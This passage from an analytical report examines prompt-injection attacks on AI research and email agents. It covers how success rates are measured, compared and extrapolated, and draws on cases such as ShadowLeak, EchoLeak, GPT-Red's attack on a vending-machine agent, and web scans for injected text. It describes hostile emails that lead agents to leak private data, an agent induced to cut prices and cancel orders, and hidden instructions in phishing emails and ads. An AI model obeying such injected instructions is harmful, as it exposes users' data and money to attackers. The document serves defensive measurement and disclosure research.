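| User's request | Given as an example | Given exactly |
| Threat model | A stranger who can send one email | An email from outside |
| Safeguards | Those of the live product, not listed | Not stated |
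| Number of runs | Not stated | Not stated |
| What counts as success | Private data reaches the attacker's server | "Worked" |
| Who or what judges success | Not stated | Not stated |
| When the testers stopped | Not stated | Not stated |

Radware's threat model also omits the researchers' access to parts of the agent's reasoning, which they used while writing the email to work out what was blocking the attack. Anyone with a subscription could have done the same at the time, but a team repeating the work on a product that hides its reasoning would have a harder task.

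The test date matters because companies change hosted products without notice. A team that tried Radware's ShadowLeak attack in mid-August 2025 would presumably have seen it fail every time. OpenAI had not yet acknowledged the repair, so the team could not have told whether Radware was wrong or the product had changed. With ordinary software, a tester can install the old version and check. In its *Bounty Program Guidelines*, which apply across its products, Microsoft asks for the version, installed updates, any special configuration and steps that work on a fresh install. Only the developer of a hosted agent can provide equivalent information or access, by naming the model version in the product or keeping old versions available to testers.

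A perfect success rate is stronger evidence when it comes from more runs. If an attack succeeds in five runs out of five, its true rate could be as low as 55%. That lower limit rises to 74% for 10 out of 10 and 86% for 20 out of 20. Radware's 100% may come from as few as five runs or from hundreds.

Reproducibility depends partly on the rule for when to stop testing, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a team writes ten versions of an email, each with a true success rate of 50%, tries each version five times and reports the best result. At least one version has a 27% chance of succeeding all five times, and the team could mistake it for a perfect attack. Radware also tried several versions before the one it reports, though the early failures show that its versions were not equally good. A team can avoid this problem by choosing a version first, then fixing the number of further runs and publishing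 the result of only those runs.

Most obviously, another team needs the attack itself, but publishing it conflicts with safety. Radware printed a complete example email in September 2025, after OpenAI had fixed the flaw. Six months later, OpenAI printed only part of that email. Microsoft lets researchers describe their work in general terms once a flaw is fixed, but they must wait another 30 days before publishing details that would make attacks easier. Anthropic supports publication in its public programme but wants researchers to wait for its written confirmation. Its separate programme for jailbreaks and similar problems, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

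A fixed delay makes sense for ordinary software because it gives customers time to install the fix. OpenAI can fix ChatGPT for everyone at once, so its own users gain little from a further 30 days. The greater danger is to users of other products, because attacks that beat one company's model often work on weaker ones. Radware says the same pattern would work through any connector that feeds text to deep research, such as shared files or calendar invites. It also says many variations of its email would have worked, so a fix that stopped the published email might have left some of these working.

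Secrecy also has drawbacks. The title of The Next Web's article indicates that the three companies paid for reports of flaws in their agents and then kept quiet about the flaws. A customer who doesn't know about a flaw can't check whether anyone used it, and a rival developer can't test its own agent against it. Outsiders also have to take the developer's word that the repair works.

Most of the table can be public without helping an attacker. A tester could publish the request, the rest of the mailbox, the scoring program, the number of runs and the result of each, and share the text of the attack email only with the developer and other testers who agree to keep it private. A public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could rerun the test and publish the rate it obtained. The full text matters less over time, as developers train against known attacks. Another team would learn more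 by following the same procedure with a new email.

### When two rates can be compared

Even when two tests are fully documented, their success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out when a comparison is justified. The paper is about jailbreaks, but most of its argument applies equally to injected emails.

The first condition, conceptual coherence, requires both rates to estimate the same quantity. That quantity depends on the system and its settings, the attacker's goals, what counts as success, and how the tester combines repeated tries into one result. OpenAI's figures for GPT-Red, for example, fail this condition because one is a share of scenarios and the other is a share of queries.

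Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of responses per request can matter, using a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues that compared two ways of jailbreaking Llama 2 13B Chat. The new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and the older one on 31%. But the new method drew 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising, while the older method got a single response at the end of its search. An attack with only a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. These rates therefore do not show which method is better. A fairer comparison would have given the older method 392 tries too.

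They then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in a study by Chu and colleagues had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but the jailbreak method clearly contributed less than the 88% suggests.

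The same check would improve tests of adaptive attackers. If an automated attacker rewrites an email 50 times and eventually succeeds, the tester should also send the original email 50 times, because some of the apparent benefit of adapting may come from having more tries.

The second condition is measurement validity, which means that the test measures what it claims to. The attacker's goals have to be examples of the harm in question. Chouldechova and colleagues judged only one of ten requests that Chu and colleagues had treated as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities to be a clear violation. Chu and colleagues had reported a particularly high success rate for this category, but a model that answers a harmless question hasn't failed. An injection test has the same problem if the attacker's goal is something the user wouldn't mind.

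Validity also depends on the judge making similar errors on both systems. If *α* is the true success rate, *TPR* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *FPR* the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes, the rate the tester should expect to record is

recorded ASR = *TPR* × *α* + *FPR* × (1 − *α*)

Success rates for two systems may not be comparable even if the same judge scores both with equal accuracy. In an example from the paper, attacks truly succeed half the time against each system, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the recorded rates are 46% and 60%. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes. On the second, it recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures.

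Real judges do treat systems differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which a fixed rule gave success rates of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed the order of the two models. Something similar could easily happen with research agents. One agent may not mention a hostile email while another describes it at length to warn the user, and a model judge could mistake the description for obedience.

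A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

*α* = (recorded ASR − *FPR*) / (*TPR* − *FPR*)

In the example, this gives 50% for both systems. The tester has to estimate each system's error rates separately by having people check a sample of its runs. When attacks rarely succeed, that sample needs plenty of real successes, or the estimate of *TPR* will be very rough. For a leak like ShadowLeak, a planted marker largely avoids the problem.

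Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to find examples of bad behaviour. Much of Radware's work was of this kind. It found a flaw for OpenAI to repair, and the number of runs hardly mattered for that purpose. To use Radware's 100% as a measurement, or to compare it with OpenAI's 50%, readers need both companies to report how many runs they made and which email they used.

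## From test results to attacks in the real world

The attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an agent obeys a hostile email after a tester has planted the email and requested a report that leads the agent to it. Outside the test, most users may never receive such an email, and those who do may never ask for a report that leads the agent to it. An ASR of 5% therefore does not mean that the agent will leak the data of 5% of its users.

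### From a hostile email to a leak

One example is the email that tells the agent to put a private address into a web search. The table covers 100,000 users of a research agent over a year, and all of its numbers are fictional.

| Step | Share that passes | Users left |
|---|---|---|
| Someone sends the user a hostile email | 2% | 2,000 |
| The email gets past the spam filter | 50% | 1,000 |
| The user's request leads the agent to read it | 20% | 200 |
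| The agent can reach the private data and has a way to send it out | 60% | 120 |
| The model obeys | 5% | 6 |
| The safeguards miss the transfer | 30% | 1.8 |

Fewer than two users in 100,000 lose data, although the model obeys one hostile email in 20. The risk per user is the product of the six shares:

0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.000018, or 0.0018%

A test of the model alone would give the 5% figure. A test of the finished product would combine the last two steps and give 1.5%. Neither test measures how often anyone sends such an email. A leak does no harm until somebody uses the data, which would add a seventh step.

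Each share has to be a share of the cases that passed the previous step. Suppose 1,800 of the 2,000 emails are crude and work 1% of the time when the agent reads them, while 200 are skilful and work 41% of the time, so the average is still 5%. If the spam filter stops 1,000 crude emails and no skilful ones, it stops half of all the emails, as before, but those that get through work 9% of the time. The expected number of leaks rises from 1.8 to 3.2. A tester who used the 5% average for all the emails would underestimate the leaks by almost half.

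For someone the attacker has picked out, such as a company's finance director, the first share in the chain is 100%, and a single email leaks data 0.09% of the time. Fifty emails over a year would give about a 4% chance of at least one leak, or more if the attacker learns from the failures.

### Where tests overstate and understate the danger

Testers usually set several of these shares to 100%. They put the hostile email straight into the mailbox, so it never passes through a spam filter. Gray Swan's replayed runs begin after the agent has encountered the injected text, and the organisers of its public competition asked developers to switch off any separate filters.

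Luo and colleagues report that agents targeted by WARP, an attack on user-written web pages, retrieved the altered page in only 57% to 76% of runs. The attack could not work in the other runs, so a test that handed agents the page directly would have overstated the danger. In the researchers' own sandbox, the agent searched a small set of pages and read at least one of the attacker's pages in 99% to 100% of runs, so the experiment is almost no guide to how hard it is to get a page read.

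Curated attacks, such as the Gray Swan set that OpenAI used on GPT-6 Astra, also raise attack success rates, because an ordinary criminal's first email is unlikely to be as good.

Other features of tests make the danger look smaller than it is. Resistance to known attacks is weak evidence of resistance to new ones, as CAISI found when fresh attacks raised the success rate on one model from 11% to 81%. Tests also use far fewer emails than a popular product may read. OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, resisted all 16,600 hostile emails in its bulk test. Even on the most favourable assumption, that result is compatible with a true attack success rate of 0.02%, or 200 successes per million hostile emails.

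Attackers can also wait longer than a test run lasts, which is only minutes or hours. They can hold back an email until the developer releases a new model, or send one every week until the user makes a request broad enough that the agent reads one.

Failures in a hosted product are unlikely to be independent, because all its users depend on much the same model and safeguards. A malicious email that succeeds against one user's agent will probably succeed against many others. An average of 1.8 leaks a year could therefore mean one or two leaks every year, or none for 99 years and 180 in the hundredth. A test that samples attacks at random could easily miss the rare attack that causes those 180 leaks.

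### Why researchers rarely attack the real product

Of the 34 studies that Luo and colleagues surveyed, 19 (55.9%) ran their experiments on simulated or offline collections of documents, 11 (32.4%) used the live web, and the other four inserted controlled content into real search results.

Some of these labels are debatable. For example, the survey counts Pan and colleagues' *FORGE* as simulated, although it added false documents to real search results. Reclassifying it would lower the simulated share only to 52.9%, still more than half.

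Nine of the 34 studies targeted deep-research systems, and four of those nine used the live web. They covered harmful requests from users, guardrails, made-up references and leaks through network traffic. None of the 34 planted false or hostile content and tracked it through a commercial research product to the finished report.

That finding covers only research papers. The survey excluded company blogs and news reports, so it leaves out Radware's ShadowLeak, which took data out of a test mailbox through ChatGPT's deep research. Zhu and colleagues came close with Gemini Deep Research, but they gave it the misleading documents as local sources, so their test doesn't show whether its search would have found them.

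The main obstacle is ethical. To poison a commercial product from end to end, a researcher has to publish false content on the real web, where other people and agents may find it. For this reason, the WARP study did not attack commercial products.

The live web also changes during a study. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) identified 4,608 injections in the visible or hidden elements of web pages from an October 2025 crawl. When they loaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 of the injections (34%) were gone, though some sites may have shown automated browsers a different page. A team repeating a live test three months later could get a different result even if the agent hadn't changed.

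Luo and colleagues propose frozen web snapshots as a compromise. Researchers would share a fixed copy of part of the web, plant attacks in it through a common interface and swap in different ranking methods. Nobody outside the experiment could come across the false pages, and another team could rerun the test exactly. For commercial products, the survey recommends working with the vendor in a controlled copy of the product's environment.

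A snapshot would give a decent estimate of how often an agent believes or obeys what it reads. It would be less useful for estimating how often the agent finds the hostile page, because that depends on a commercial search engine whose ranking outsiders can't copy. This limitation matters a lot when an attacker is trying to get an unknown website into a report, and much less when the attacker edits a page that agents already read.

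The ethical obstacle is much smaller for a mailbox. A tester can open an account, fill it with invented messages and send it the hostile email, which nobody else will read. Radware's demonstration shows that outsiders can attack a commercial research agent this way. But a test account lacks realism. It may hold a few dozen messages where a real one holds thousands, and the tester can't borrow real mailboxes without exposing other people's emails. A shared, invented mailbox with several years of correspondence would serve the same purpose for connected data as the frozen snapshot would for the web.

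### An attack prepared in simulation

OpenAI has tested whether attacks that succeed in simulation also work on a running system. The target was an AI agent, built by Andon Labs, that manages a vending machine in OpenAI's office. OpenAI gave GPT-Red, its automated attacker, a description of the system and access to a simulated agent that closely resembled the real one. GPT-Red could send attacks to the simulated agent and see which tools it called in response.

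After revising its attacks in simulation, GPT-Red attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result in July 2026.

This is good evidence that a simulation can be realistic enough to prepare a real attack. But it covers only one system, and OpenAI's summary gives no success rate for the live agent. Several steps of the chain were also certain from the start. GPT-Red could reach the agent, the agent had the authority to change prices and cancel orders, and the attack did not depend on a user making a suitable request.

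The experiment matters for research agents mainly because an attacker could prepare in a similar way. Anyone who subscribes to a research product can connect their own mailbox and try emails on it until one works. This test setup would resemble the target even more closely than GPT-Red's simulation, since it would run on the same product. The attacker still wouldn't know what the victim would ask or what else was in the victim's mailbox, and the developer might notice the repeated attempts.

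### Flaws that researchers demonstrated

Most of the well-known cases of injection in real products are demonstrations by researchers. In one of them, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), Microsoft's Copilot could read a hostile email while summarising a mailbox and send files from OneDrive, SharePoint and Teams to an attacker. The victim did not have to open the email or click on anything.

Hive Security, a security site, describes EchoLeak as if it had happened to a real victim, whose files were gone within forty seconds, but also calls it the first exploit of its kind "demonstrated" in a production system. A demonstration proves that the whole path from email to leak existed in the product, which a test of the model alone cannot prove, but it does not show that a criminal used that path.

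EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 out of 10 reflects how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how bad the result would be, not the probability of an attack. A flaw can score 9.3 even if nobody has ever attacked a real user with it, and it keeps the score after the developer has fixed it.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July 2026 that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days. The targets included Claude for Chrome, which works in the user's browser, and one of the attacks used poisoned memory. An attack that stays in an agent's memory could do damage in a later session, after a typical test has ended and recorded the attack as a failure.

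Counting demonstrations would be a poor way to track the danger. The count rises when more researchers look for flaws, and bug bounties pay them to look. It also leaves out most failed attempts, because a team that fails to break a product seldom has anything to publish.

### Injected text on live sites

Khodayari and colleagues made one of the largest measurements of injections that people have put on the web. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Many matches came from tutorials, source code and articles about prompt injection, so they checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 of the 27,860 candidates as injections, on 9,676 pages. Two search services for internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312, for a total of 15,387.

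The confirmed pages make up about eight in every million addresses. A research agent that read 100 random pages for each report would encounter one of them in roughly one report in 1,200. Real agents don't read at random, and the true figure could be lower or higher. Khodayari and colleagues found fewer injections on the most popular sites, but they missed any injection that was disguised, written in another language or worded in a way they hadn't thought of.

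An agent might not see the text even on those pages. About half of the 15,387 injections were in HTTP headers, lines that a server sends along with a page, so a model that receives only the page's text would not see them.

Few of the injections appear to be attempted theft. About 4,000 tried to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 tried to detect AI visitors, and 1,500 tried to improve somebody's reputation. The last group is the most relevant to research agents because those injections are meant to change what a report concludes. In the Common Crawl data, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections, and only 220 were in comments or other user contributions. The kind of edit that WARP relies on therefore seems rare so far, at least when the edit contains an instruction.

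Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 different ones and asked 13 models to summarise the pages, giving each model four versions of every page. A person read all 5,200 results.

| Models | Runs | Followed the injection | Failed with an error | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 16.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium, open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 14.2% | 20.7% |
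| Large, open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 12.0% | 13.8% |
| Closed-source | 800 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 25.1% |

Overall, the models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. Some of these successes were harmless, such as a summary in German. In six runs, the model recognised the injection and followed it anyway, so a warning to the user doesn't prove that the attack failed.

Injections worked in 3.9% of runs when the model received the page as plain text, 1.1% when it received the page's full code and 0.2% when it received the complete server response. The code can show that a passage was invisible to human readers, a clue that plain text removes. Part of the difference is spurious, though, because some models couldn't process the longer versions. With complete server responses, 25.8% of runs ended in an error. A similar effect could well occur with email. If a connector reduces a formatted message to plain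 text, it removes any sign that the sender hid a paragraph from the user, so a mailbox test should deliver messages in the form the product uses.

The summaries came from a model without tools, so the study doesn't measure how injections affect complete agents. But its results suggest that most injections now on the web are much weaker than those in red-teaming competitions.

Google reached a similar conclusion from several versions of the same web archive. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses or keep AI agents away, and a small number of injections aimed at stealing data. These were unsophisticated, and Google saw no sign that attackers were making wide use of published research on data theft. Injections in its malicious category rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google's post gives no absolute numbers, so the scale of the rise is unknown.

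Security companies that study live attacks found some with a clearer criminal purpose. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, from the research team at Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that checks advertisements. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had beaten a working ad checker. It ranks attacks by what they were meant to achieve, because defenders rarely see which ones succeed. (The article also carries a notice telling AI agents not to obey the examples in it, which a careless scan could count as one more injection.)

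Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published evidence of injections on live sites in the same week that Google did. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. A research agent that only reads can't make such a payment, but the attack shows that some people now expect to earn money from such attacks.

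Suppliers whose services a user has chosen can also inject instructions, so a threat model that includes only anonymous strangers would be incomplete. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that Alibaba's cloud business had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and for the agents' operating instructions. The company described this as a measure against abuse and said in December 2026 that it would stop.

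These web scans reveal little about email. The archive that Google and Khodayari and colleagues used contains only public pages, so nobody can search it for hostile messages in private mailboxes. The best evidence comes from companies that filter mail. Mascellino's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (2026) reports that one of them, Barracuda, found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. Somebody is therefore trying the first step of the chain in real mailboxes, but the discovery does not show how many of those emails reach an agent or how many agents obey them.

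More attempts may follow. In July 2026, Proofpoint described tools for indirect injection that criminals were already advertising for sale, though it called them experimental. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) adds that sellers offered them by subscription. If the tools work, they would increase the share of users who receive a hostile email and probably improve the quality of those emails.

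The scans also can't find misleading content that contains no instructions, such as an agenda-seeding page, because the scans only search for phrases addressed to AI systems. The field measurements therefore leave out the kind of page that did the most damage in the Peking University sandbox.

### Confirmed victims

None of these field reports documents a confirmed theft from a real user through a deep-research agent, though such thefts may have occurred. The security company Darktrace wrote in *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email* (May 2026) that prompt injection had only a handful of attested victims. That count covers AI systems of every kind, so it doesn't show how many cases involved research agents.

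A news report of data theft by an AI agent may not be about a victim's agent obeying hostile emails. In September, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) covered what Spain's data protection agency reported as the country's first data breach carried out with agentic AI. The agent seems to have been the attacker's own tool. If so, the case has nothing to do with whether a victim's agent obeys such emails.

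A lack of confirmed victims is weak evidence of safety when victims are unlikely to notice the theft. In an attack like ShadowLeak, the user never opens the hostile email, and the data leaves from the developer's servers. No outsider knows what share of thefts victims discover and report, but suppose it is 1% and a thorough search finds no reports. About 300 thefts could still have occurred, since there would be a 5% chance of finding no reports even with that many.

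The developer is in a much better position to know what happens in real attacks. In March 2026, OpenAI wrote that attacks on ChatGPT most often try to extract secret information from a conversation. In most cases it knows of, the attack fails because the agent refuses. In the cases where the agent is convinced, which OpenAI calls rare, a check on outgoing data called Safe Url asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it.

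OpenAI gives no figures with this statement, so outsiders can't check how many attacks it knows of, how many came from criminals rather than researchers, or how often Safe Url missed a transfer. The statement could also be true while many successful attacks go undetected. Suppose 1,000 attacks take place, the agent refuses 900, Safe Url stops 80 and 20 succeed. If OpenAI learns of all the failed attacks but only two of the successful ones, it knows of 982 attacks, of which the agent refused 92%. It would be correct to say that most fail, even though only the attackers would know about the other 18 leaks.

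The cases OpenAI knows of could make attacks look more or less successful than they are. Researchers mostly report attacks that work, since bug bounties don't pay for failures. But successful thefts may also be undercounted, because they can look like ordinary web searches in the developer's records, while a refusal or a blocked transfer leaves a trace. OpenAI also says that filters which try to recognise malicious text usually miss fully developed attacks, so a company that used such a filter to count attacks would miss them too.

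OpenAI could narrow the uncertainty without revealing anything useful to attackers. Each quarter, it could publish how many deep research transfers Safe Url stopped, how many of the warnings users overrode, and how many stopped transfers in a random sample its staff traced to hostile text. These figures would omit thefts that Safe Url missed, so the company would also need to search a sample of completed runs for private data that left without a warning.
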